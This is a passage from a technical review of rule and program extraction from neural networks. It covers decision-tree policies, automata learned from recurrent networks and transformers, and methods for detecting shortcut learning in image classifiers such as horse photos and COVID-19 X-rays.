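Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks in 10,000 games. Collisions occurred in 0.2% of them, close to the 0.3% calculated for the trees. This is reassuring, but all the evidence about the networks comes from the simulation, which doesn't require a tree. Farooq and Iqbal also report that only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common such states are. If they make up less than 7% of all states, the trees are less faithful there than elsewhere.

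An extracted program can be compared exactly with its network when the task is small enough to list every state. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) extracted logic programs from networks on a task with 16,944 reachable states. The paper calculates a bound on the reward lost by using the program in place of the network. The calculation uses the states where the two disagree, how often the network visits them, and how much better the network's action is than the program's. But anyone who has recorded the network's action in every reachable state can check the network directly.

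The tree is meant to replace the network. Bastani and colleagues set out to learn policies that are easy to verify, and Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write of their trees in *MAVIPER* that the "goal is to deploy these policies, not the expert ones". If the tree is in control, nobody needs a guarantee about the network used to train it. The tree's guarantee still depends on the model of the game, and it doesn't help anyone who has to judge a network already in use. Judging such a network requires testing it or verifying it directly, as researchers did for ACAS Xu. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reviews methods for this.

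Replacing the network with a tree can also reduce performance. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) extracted trees with up to 1,024 end points from ten networks. Most of the trees performed about as well as their networks. But the tree scored 1,815 points to the network's 3,917 on a simulated two-legged walker, and 5,023 to 8,898 on a simulated running robot.

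### Better trees than imitation can find

A tree meant to replace the network can be chosen for the reward it earns rather than for how well it imitates the network. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, search for the tree of a given size that earns the most reward. They write the rules of the task and the structure of the tree as one large optimisation problem and give it to a standard solver. The solver can sometimes prove that no tree of that size does better.

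They compared this method with VIPER on 13 tasks, limiting the trees to three tests per path. VIPER's teacher was the best policy, calculated exactly, so a badly trained network could not explain its results. After two hours, the direct search had found a better tree on eight tasks and an equally good one on three. With random play scored as 0 and the best policy as 1, it scored 0.68 on a large grid with holes to avoid, and VIPER scored 0.19. VIPER had used some of its few tests to imitate the teacher in parts of the grid that its own tree never reached. On an XOR task, where trees grown one test at a time do badly, the direct search scored 1.00 and VIPER 0.34.

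*SPOT* (2025), which describes a newer method for optimising tree policies, calls this problem the "imitation gap". But Vos and Verwer's method needs a complete description of the task, and the solver's running time can grow exponentially. VIPER did clearly better on noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which has 2,424 states. It also needs only a simulator, so it can handle tasks that nobody could describe in full.

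Imitation can also fail when several players have to cooperate, because a tree trained alongside expert networks may fail when its partners are also trees. Milani and colleagues instead grow all of a team's trees together, one level at a time, and predict what the other trees will do. In one game, two defenders have to cover two targets without revealing to an opponent which one is real. Against a range of opponents, defenders grown together succeeded 44 percentage points more often than defenders grown separately. The separate trees mostly tested information about the real target, which could give it away, whereas each of the joint trees mostly tested its defender's position relative to a different target.

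### Verifiable but not readable

A 769-node tree has 384 tests and 385 end points. A solver can handle that easily, but a person can't follow it as a description of how to play Pong. Kohler and colleagues criticize VIPER for this. Their criticism is fair if the aim is understanding, but Bastani and colleagues aimed only at verification. Farooq and Iqbal call their trees, which have about 1,800 tests each, "verifiable artifacts". For human auditors, they suggest extracting only the parts that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

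Kohler and colleagues limit the size of the tree from the start and turn it into a short Python program. Its tests can compare two quantities, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle, whereas an ordinary tree needs many tests to do this. Reading their Pong program showed that one of its six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball so closely that the two heights are 99.9% correlated. The program played worse in an altered game where the opponent stands still after hitting the ball. Replacing the paddle's height with the ball's in that test fixed the problem without hurting normal play.

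This is a useful discovery about the program, but it doesn't establish that the network also relied on the opponent. The opponent's height and the ball's are so highly correlated that a tree could use the opponent's even if the network used the ball's. Running the network in the altered game would help settle this. If the network did have the flaw, editing the program would not fix the network.

In another game, Seaquest, the reward doesn't encourage players to bring rescued divers to the surface. Adding one line to the extracted program raised the share of games in which the program saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%.

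Ringer and Tokic instead shorten finished trees by removing the least-used parts, as long as the average reward stays high enough. This reduced a cart-pole tree to six end points with no loss of performance. But a branch that matters in only 12 of 100 million games has almost no effect on average reward, so this method could remove the tests that prevent rare failures. Any safety proof has to be repeated on the shortened tree.

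The terms a rule set uses can matter as much as its length. Garrido-Merchán extracted nine rules about objects such as keys and doors from a network trained on an 8-by-8 grid. The rules also worked on 6-by-6 and 16-by-16 grids, where trees that used grid coordinates scored zero. On cart-pole, which has no such objects, the extracted rules did not beat VIPER's trees in any of 15 runs.

It remains unclear how well people understand any of these policies. Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four kinds of Pong policy, and their programs got the best ratings. But the participants did not have to predict what a policy would do. Ringer and Tokic measured only the number of end points and acknowledge that user studies are still needed.

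### Image inputs

Most of these trees don't take images as input. In VIPER's Atari experiment, the network received the screen, but the tree received positions and velocities. Kohler and colleagues read object positions from the game's memory. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes VIPER as limited to tasks with few inputs. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes using models trained on images and text to obtain meaningful features instead of having people design them by hand.

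*ReShap* (2026) extracts trees from networks that play Atari games from images, but the trees test 16 features computed by a neural network. Readers can't relate a condition on feature F7 to the game until someone works out what F7 represents. The same method gives readable conditions on position, speed and angle for a lunar landing task with eight physical inputs. The paper shows the trees cut down to three levels, but its fidelity scores are for the full trees. One type of agent always took the same action in both Atari games, so its trees have a single end point and high fidelity is trivial.

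A proof about one of these image-based trees would also not cover the network that computes the features, and that network might turn two very different screens into the same 16 numbers.

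## Formal languages: automata extracted from recurrent networks

The networks in the earlier cases take a fixed number of inputs for each decision. A recurrent network reads a sequence of any length, one symbol at a time, and carries forward a list of numbers called its hidden state. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the next symbol:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

After the network reads the last symbol, a classifier accepts or rejects the string based on the final hidden state. The network's language is the set of strings it accepts.

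A finite automaton suits a recurrent network better than interval rules do, because the network has no fixed list of inputs to put conditions on. Like the network, the automaton reads one symbol at a time and moves from state to state, but it has a limited number of states, which a person can draw as a diagram. Each move is a rule, such as "in state A, on symbol 0, go to state B".

For example, this automaton accepts strings of 0s and 1s that never contain two 0s in a row:

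| State | Meaning | On 0 | On 1 | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | No "00" so far; the last symbol, if any, was 1 | B | A | yes |
| B | No "00" so far; the last symbol was 0 | C | A | yes |
| C | "00" has occurred | C | C | no |

On the string 0100, the automaton starts in state A, moves to B, back to A, to B again and then to C, and rejects the string. State C is called a garbage state because no further input can make the string acceptable again.

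### Learning an automaton from questions

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an automaton from a "teacher" that can answer whether a string belongs to the language (a membership query) and whether a proposed automaton is correct (an equivalence query). If the automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample.

L* relies on the fact that two strings can share a state if no continuation tells them apart. It keeps a table with strings as rows and continuations as columns. For the language without "00", it starts with the empty string and the continuation "nothing". The empty string, 0 and 1 all belong to the language, so L* proposes a single state that accepts everything. Suppose the teacher returns the counterexample 00. L* adds the continuation "0" and creates a new state whenever a row differs from all the existing ones:

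| String | Followed by nothing | Followed by 0 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | yes | A |
| 0 | yes | no | B |
| 00 | no | no | C |
| 1 | yes | yes | A |
| 01 | yes | yes | A |
| 000 | no | no | C |
| 001 | no | no | C |

These rows give exactly the three-state automaton above. L* needed one counterexample and 11 different membership queries.

### The network as teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network as the teacher. Membership queries are easy, since the program just runs the string through the network. Equivalence queries are the hard part, because no program can try infinitely many strings. Their method divides the network's hidden states into regions, at first just one, and works as follows:

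1. Starting from the empty string, follow the network and the proposed automaton in parallel, trying short strings first.
2. If they disagree on a string, return it to L* as a counterexample.
3. If two strings reach the same region but different states of the automaton, find a continuation that separates those two states. Add it to every string that has reached the region and run the results through the network.
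4. If the network disagrees with the automaton on any of these longer strings, return that string as a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, so split it and start the comparison again.
5. Stop when the regions and the automaton no longer conflict.

Suppose L* has proposed the three-state automaton and there is still only one region. The empty string and 0 share that region, but the automaton puts them in different states, A and B. The continuation "0" separates A from B, so the program runs the strings 0 and 00 through the network. If the network accepts 00, the program has found a counterexample. If the network rejects 00, the program splits the region.

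Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, proved by computer that if such a teacher gives only genuine counterexamples, the learned automaton is never larger than the smallest correct one, and learning ends if some finite automaton can describe the language. But the result is only certain to be correct if the teacher never approves a wrong automaton. The method of Weiss and colleagues gives only genuine counterexamples, because it checks each one on the network, but it can still approve a wrong automaton.

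### Errors that testing had missed

Weiss and colleagues started with the seven Tomita grammars, small languages of 0s and 1s that researchers have long used as benchmarks, and trained one network on each. Six of the networks made no errors on the validation strings, and the seventh scored 99.94%. The method extracted the correct automaton from every network in under two seconds.

They also trained 54 networks on random languages whose automata had five or ten states. The method arrived at the correct automaton for 36 of them within 30 seconds. For one of the others, it stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton for a five-state language.

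The more interesting results came from networks that made no errors on their training and test strings. For the three below, the method soon found short strings that they wrongly accepted. The times are for the search that found each network's first error.

| Language | Training and test strings | Wrongly accepted | Search time | States in last automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 + 2,000 | 25.net, 5x.nem, 2hs.net | 1.6 s | 134 |
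| Letters with the digits 1 to 5 in order | 20,000 + 2,000 | aca11, blw11 | 85 s | 118 |
| Lists in square brackets | 20,000 + 2,000 | [0,F and other malformed lists | 7 s | 441 |

A fourth network was trained to recognize balanced parentheses with letters scattered among them, and made no errors on 44,697 training strings. Each automaton L* proposed was correct up to a certain nesting depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. After reaching depth 8, the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

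With the same 400-second limit, random search reached only depth 2 on this network and found none of its errors. On the email network, it found no counterexamples beyond the one the researchers had supplied.

### Why extraction found them

The test strings came from the same source as the training strings. Weiss and colleagues generated valid email addresses with a program and made invalid ones by altering valid ones. Valid addresses from the generator they describe have at least nine characters, so a string like 25.net could arise only if an alteration removed three or more. A network can classify every test string correctly and still misclassify short strings of a kind it has rarely or never seen.

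Random strings are a poor substitute. There are about 3 billion six-character strings over the 38 symbols in the email task. Even if the network accepted every string made of two letters or digits followed by ".net", only 1,296 of the 3 billion would be errors of this kind. The random search tried up to 1,000 strings of each length, so it had about a 1 in 2,300 chance of finding one.

To choose its strings, the extraction method looks for places where the network's hidden states seem to merge two situations that the automaton keeps apart, then adds the continuation that should separate them. It also starts with short strings, which were underrepresented in the test set.

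The researchers also had an exact definition of a valid email address, so when the network and the automaton disagreed, they could tell which was wrong. Of the seven counterexamples the program found for the email network, three were errors by the network and four by the automaton.

Extraction found errors even when the automaton described the network poorly. The 134-state email automaton agreed with the network barely more often than chance on the training strings. In the digit task, L* proposed the correct automaton for the intended language after 9.5 seconds, but the first error appeared only 85 seconds later. Anyone who had stopped at that automaton would have wrongly concluded that the network was correct.

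### Which grammars resist extraction

Older methods divide the hidden states into regions before extraction begins. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested one that groups nearby states using k-means, a standard algorithm. They trained several types of recurrent network on the Tomita grammars and made 130 extractions for each combination of network and grammar, varying the starting hidden state and the number of groups.

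They sorted the grammars by the share r of strings of length N that belong to the language, using a measure they call entropy:

H = 1 + lim log₂( r(1 − r) ) / N, as N grows

| Grammar | Strings that belong | How many of length N | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | One | 0 |
| 2 | "10" repeated | One if N is even | 0 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | Grows like N³ | 0 |
| 3 | No odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | Exponential, but a vanishing share | between 0 and 1 |
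| 4 | No "000" | About 1.84ᴺ | 0.88 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and of 1s | Half of all strings if N is even | 1 |
| 6 | Number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | About a third of all strings | 1 |

Grammars 5 and 6 were the hardest. In grammar 5, changing any single symbol of a valid string makes it invalid, so the network has to keep track of every symbol. Only two types of network, both multiplying the input by the hidden state, yielded correct automata for these two grammars. The LSTM and GRU, the most widely used types, never did, although they had learned their training strings perfectly.

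Wang and colleagues suspected that the hidden states of LSTMs and GRUs don't form compact groups that k-means can find. Weiss and colleagues' results support this, since their method extracted both grammars from GRUs by splitting regions only where necessary. The two teams trained different networks, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the difficulty came at least partly from the extraction method.

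An automaton could also be almost perfectly accurate and still be incorrect. On grammar 2, the automata from one simple type of network were close to 100% accurate, but only about 10% of them were correct.

### Limits of automata

No finite automaton can recognise balanced parentheses at every nesting depth, because it would need a separate state for each number of open parentheses. An automaton extracted from a network that can do this will therefore match the network only up to some depth.

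Large alphabets are a practical problem for L*, which has to test every symbol in every state. An automaton with 100 states and a vocabulary of 50,000 words would take at least 5 million membership queries. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method for very large or infinite alphabets that learns from recorded runs instead of queries.

L* also builds a huge automaton from a network that is nearly right but has scattered errors, because it must reproduce each error, which may require new states.

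The most serious limit is the lack of proof that the automaton matches the network. When the search stops, the two may still disagree on some longer string. The verifiers that proved rules about ACAS Xu work on networks with a fixed number of inputs, whereas a language can contain strings of any length. A program can check exactly whether an automaton ever accepts a forbidden pattern, but as with the Pong trees, the proof would not cover the network.

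### Automata from transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no hidden state that passes from one symbol to the next. Attention instead lets each position draw directly on other positions. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore first simulates the transformer as a machine with continuous states. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that an automaton extracted this way describes a recurrent imitation of the transformer. They apply the method of Weiss and colleagues directly to the transformer, treating the activations just before the output as the state.

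They trained small transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100. For five of their seven languages, they extracted the intended automaton in all three runs, each time within 0.3 seconds. They conclude that their method finds faithful automata when a transformer has learned its language.

The results for parity, the language of strings with an odd number of 1s, show that extraction can miss a network's errors if it stops early. The transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and near the end of long strings they did no better than guessing. Yet in two of the three runs, the method returned the correct automaton for parity in under a quarter of a second. It had evidently compared only short strings, on which the transformer was still right.

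Extraction was more informative about transformers trained only on valid strings. One group was trained on strings containing only 1s. The extracted automata matched these transformers on every test string but lacked the garbage state, so the transformers had not learned that a 0 makes a string invalid. Adriaensen and Maene point out that a common accuracy measure would miss this kind of fault because it ignores everything after the first symbol the network marks as invalid.

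### Programs from transformers

An automaton may also be the wrong form for what a transformer computes. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into a programming language whose operations mirror attention, then removes every part of the program that makes little difference to the output. For a network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

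One extracted program handles brackets nested up to four deep. It allows an opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. It counts brackets, whereas an automaton would need a separate state for each depth.

Transformers for 14 of 17 formal languages still worked on strings up to three times as long as those in training, and the method produced programs for nine of these languages. It failed for all three languages whose transformers did not work on longer strings. Huang and colleagues take such failures as a sign that the network contains no simple program. That may be true, but a failed extraction is weak evidence about how a network works. The method also failed on a transformer that had learned Tomita grammar 4 without error, and on one for brackets nested up to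 three deep, although it succeeded for depths 2, 4 and 12.

They count an extraction as successful if the program matches the transformer on at least 90% of random test strings. This standard is reasonable for identifying the main algorithm, but it allows many errors like 25.net. *Weights to Code* (2026) describes another way to obtain readable programs, but it requires a specially designed transformer and so doesn't explain an ordinary one.

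An extracted machine may even describe something that training did not create. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026), small transformers learned to predict sequences from a random process with four hidden states. X grouped their activations into four clusters, estimated how often the network moved from one cluster to another, and measured how far these estimates were from the true probabilities, where zero would be a perfect match.

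| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

In the easiest case, an untrained network gave almost as good a match as the trained one, because the symbols themselves already carried most of the information. The trained network's much better match than random states therefore does not show that the extraction succeeded. Training made a clear difference only in the middle case.

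## Photographs and chest X-rays: feature extraction and hidden shortcuts

A colour photograph of 227 by 227 pixels gives a network 154,587 inputs, but rules about single pixels are useless for classifying it. The rule "if the pixel in row 40, column 112 is bright, the output is 'horse'" might fit some test photographs, but a slight turn of the camera would put a different part of the scene at that pixel. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) note in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that individual pixels have no stable meaning from one X-ray to the next. Rules for images therefore need new variables, which feature extraction supplies.

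### Principal components, discriminants and autoencoders

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. Take two neighbouring pixels in four images, and subtract each pixel's average brightness. Suppose this leaves the values (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each pixel then has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. Along a direction v = (v₁, v₂) of length 1, the variance is

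vᵀCv = 5v₁² + 8v₁v₂ + 5v₂²

where C is the covariance matrix. The maximum lies along an eigenvector of C, a direction for which Cv = λv, and λ is the variance in that direction. Here the first principal component is (1, 1)/√2, with a variance of 9, and the second is (1, −1)/√2, with a variance of 1. The first measures the brightness that the two pixels share. It accounts for 90% of the total variance, so a program that could keep only one number per image would keep this one.

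But a network's output may depend only on the second component. For example, a network that detects edges by computing x₁ − x₂ outputs 0, 0, 2 and −2 for the four images. PCA uses only the data, so it can't show which directions the network uses. Applying PCA to a layer's activations doesn't solve the problem, because later layers may not use the direction in which those activations vary most.

Linear discriminant analysis also uses the class labels. It looks for the direction w that separates the averages of two classes, m₁ and m₂, as far as possible relative to the spread within each class:

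J(w) = (wᵀ(m₁ − m₂))² / (wᵀSw)

Here S is the within-class covariance matrix, and the best direction is w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₂). Suppose S equals the matrix C above, and the class averages differ by 2 in the first pixel and are equal in the second. Then J is 0.22 along (1, 1), 0.8 for the first pixel alone and 2.22 along the best direction, (5, −4). The second pixel helps because subtracting it removes much of the shared brightness. Using a network's answers as the labels gives a direction that predicts those answers, but the network may rely on something else that is correlated with that direction.

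An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. An encoder E turns the input x into a few numbers, a decoder D turns these back into an image, and training minimises the total of ‖x − D(E(x))‖². If all the units are linear, the best k numbers capture the same directions as the first k principal components. Nonlinear units allow the network to learn curved features. For example, describing points on a circle takes two principal components, but a nonlinear autoencoder could in theory store just the angle. However, small details usually add little to the total error, so an autoencoder may leave out a hospital tag that covers 1% of an X-ray, even if a classifier relies entirely on that tag.

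Finding out whether a network uses a direction requires a test on the network. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe one based on concept activation vectors. A researcher collects images with and without some concept, such as a watermark, and records the activations a in one layer. A linear classifier that separates the two groups supplies a direction v. A newer version takes the difference between the groups' average activations. The network's sensitivity to the concept is then

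S = ∇f(a) · v

which is the rate at which its output f changes as the activations move along v. The images should all belong to one class, or v will mix the watermark with whatever else distinguishes the classes. The researcher also has to think of the watermark beforehand.

### A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

Heatmaps do not require anyone to name a concept first. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the model's output and passes it backward, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

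Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive 4 and 2. At the end, every pixel has a score, and the scores add up to the output.

The team used a standard collection of 9,963 photographs to compare a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises patches of an image with fixed formulas. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks horse pictures above others) of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model. But the network's heatmaps highlighted horses and riders, while the older model's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag that researchers had not noticed in years of using the collection.

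Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the finding by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older model no longer classified it as a horse, while the neural network's answer stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older model classified it as a horse. This shows that the tag can change the older model's answer. Establishing the rule "if the tag is present, the output is 'horse'" would require adding the tag to many different pictures and counting the exceptions.

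Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps one by one, so the team also grouped them automatically, in a procedure called spectral relevance analysis:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of L = D − W, where W records the links and the diagonal matrix D records how many links each heatmap has. Use them to estimate the number of groups.
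5. Assign the heatmaps to groups and let a person look at each group.

The fourth step works because L has one eigenvalue of zero for each group with no links to the rest. For four heatmaps linked in two separate pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. A weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes them to 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The large gap after the second value still indicates two groups. (In practice, the team used a rescaled version of L.)

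For the older model's horse pictures, the procedure found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, tags in upright pictures and tags in wide ones. The researchers already knew about the tag from individual heatmaps, so this was not a blind test. The neural network's aeroplane pictures provided a better test. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled the margins by repeating the border pixels. Around aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps by hand, and found it only after grouping them. Changing how they filled the margins strongly affected the network's output.

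Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network avoided the tag partly because it had already learned about animals from a larger collection. Such pretraining is not a general protection, though. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that shortcuts are widespread in models trained without labels, which often serve as the starting point for other models. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.)

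### COVID-19 detectors that recognised the source of an X-ray

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues suspected a flaw in the training data. The positive X-rays came from one collection and the negative ones from another, so a network could succeed by recognising which collection an X-ray came from.

They rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, taken mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. A second dataset came entirely from the region of Valencia in Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on new X-rays from the dataset they were trained on. When tested on the other dataset, one set of networks had an AUC of only 0.76 and the other only 0.70.

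When the networks' AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.76, their advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5, fell by about half, from 0.49 to 0.26. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, overstated the drop by announcing that accuracy itself had fallen by half. Simpler models did no better at new hospitals. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so patients with normal-looking lungs did not explain it.

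To identify the cues, DeGrave and colleagues first made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, which gives pixel i the score

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The program computes the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ at many points on the straight line from each of many negative X-rays x′ to x, and the average covers all these points and X-rays. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the shoulders, none of which shows whether someone has COVID-19.

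Next, the researchers trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and back. These networks changed the lungs, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. These changes show how the two collections differ, but not whether a classifier uses those differences. The classifiers reliably changed their answers on the altered X-rays, but this doesn't separate the effect of the markers from the effect of the lungs.

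The researchers edited one feature at a time. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, and in another X-ray they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders usually appear in the positive collection.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Predicted probability of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray receives the other marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | from about 1 in a million to 50% |
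| Positive X-ray receives the other marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | from 99.995% to 98.7% |
| Negative X-ray with shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | from about 1 in 76,000 to 0.8% |

As a control, they made 1,000 random swaps of patches the same size as the marker. None lowered the positive X-ray's score by more than swapping the marker did, and the published p-value implies that only four raised the negative X-ray's score by more. The marker therefore had a large effect, but it didn't determine the answer alone, since the positive X-ray stayed positive without its usual marker.

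DeGrave and colleagues defend their choice of heatmap by noting that such methods provably give importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that this isn't enough, because such scores don't reliably predict what happens when someone changes the input. The edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmaps that suggested them.

Testing at a new hospital can also miss shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so a classifier could rely on such cues and still do well at the new hospital. The researchers therefore concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, which is a reasonable inference, though they did not measure the share directly. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these networks was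 probably rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Planted shortcuts and uninformed users

Neither study could show how many other shortcuts its methods had missed. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted the shortcuts themselves so that they knew the right answer, much as the designers of the XOR task did. They used hand X-rays (for estimating a child's bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each case, they added a small hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

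To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that it did not assign to the chosen class c, added the signal and measured how often the answer changed to c:

score = P( N(x with signal) = c, given that N(x) ≠ c )

The horse example lacked this test, which measures how often the rule "if the signal is present, the output is c" holds on images where the network would otherwise give a different output. Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as flawed, and those below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as sound. A flawed network could therefore still break the rule on up to 15% of the tested images.

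They then compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that highlights only the planted signal. Identical images score 1, and unrelated images score close to 0. The table shows the results for images with the tag. In each cell, the first number is for a flawed network and the second is for a sound one.

| Heatmap method | Bone age | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
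| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlight the tag when a network relies on it, but they highlight it almost as much when the network doesn't. With the gradient method, the sound dog network even came closer to the ideal heatmap than the flawed network did. One likely reason is that a tag can slightly affect a sound network's scores without changing its answers. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test for a shortcut by editing the image, as in the horse and COVID-19 studies, but it doesn't prove that the network uses one.

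Someone who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without it. On bone age images without the tag, the heatmaps of flawed and sound networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the methods don't reveal the flaw to the user, though their own scale counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the heatmaps did differ. Their conclusion is still plausible, because a user normally has no sound network for comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

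Concept activation vectors gave fewer false alarms. They revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it. When the list of concepts omitted the planted signal, the results for flawed and sound networks looked alike.

Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

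| Explanation shown | Sound, uninformed | Sound, warned | Flawed, uninformed | Flawed, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the warned participants who saw concept scores tended to reject the flawed classifier. The explanations had some effect on uninformed participants, who were less enthusiastic about the flawed classifier than about the sound one when they saw heatmaps or concept scores. But their median rating of 3 means they were undecided, and indecision would be unlikely to stop a hospital from using a faulty model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes another way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts.

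### Shortcut detection in 2025 and 2026

Finding an unknown shortcut is still difficult. In more recent work, Delzer and Bender retested heatmap grouping under harder conditions, with little data and very few images in which the shortcut and the correct answer disagree. The method struggled when the features were complex or those images were very rare, and a medical dataset can easily have both problems.

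This also makes repairs harder, because many of them require a list of the images that contain the shortcut. One repair removes the shortcut's direction v from a layer's activations:

a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

Here v has length 1 and z is the average activation for images without the shortcut. The formula sets the component along v to its average value in those images and leaves the rest unchanged. It applies to every image, so it also removes useful information unless the genuine features lie roughly at right angles to v. Delzer and Bender found that repairs based on explanations generally worked better than the alternatives. The most consistent of these repairs adds edited images to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the answer. But there were often too few images without the usual shortcut to choose a repair's settings reliably.

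Other shortcuts are hard to see in any heatmap. The copyright tag was an easy case because it was visible and usually in the same corner. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that shortcuts may be rare or appear in different places, and that a heatmap may not show one even when the model uses it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks that detected Alzheimer's disease in brain scans used cues to the patient's sex and race that people could not see. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) looks for patterns in where a trained model finds such cues, but it starts from patient attributes that the researchers already know.

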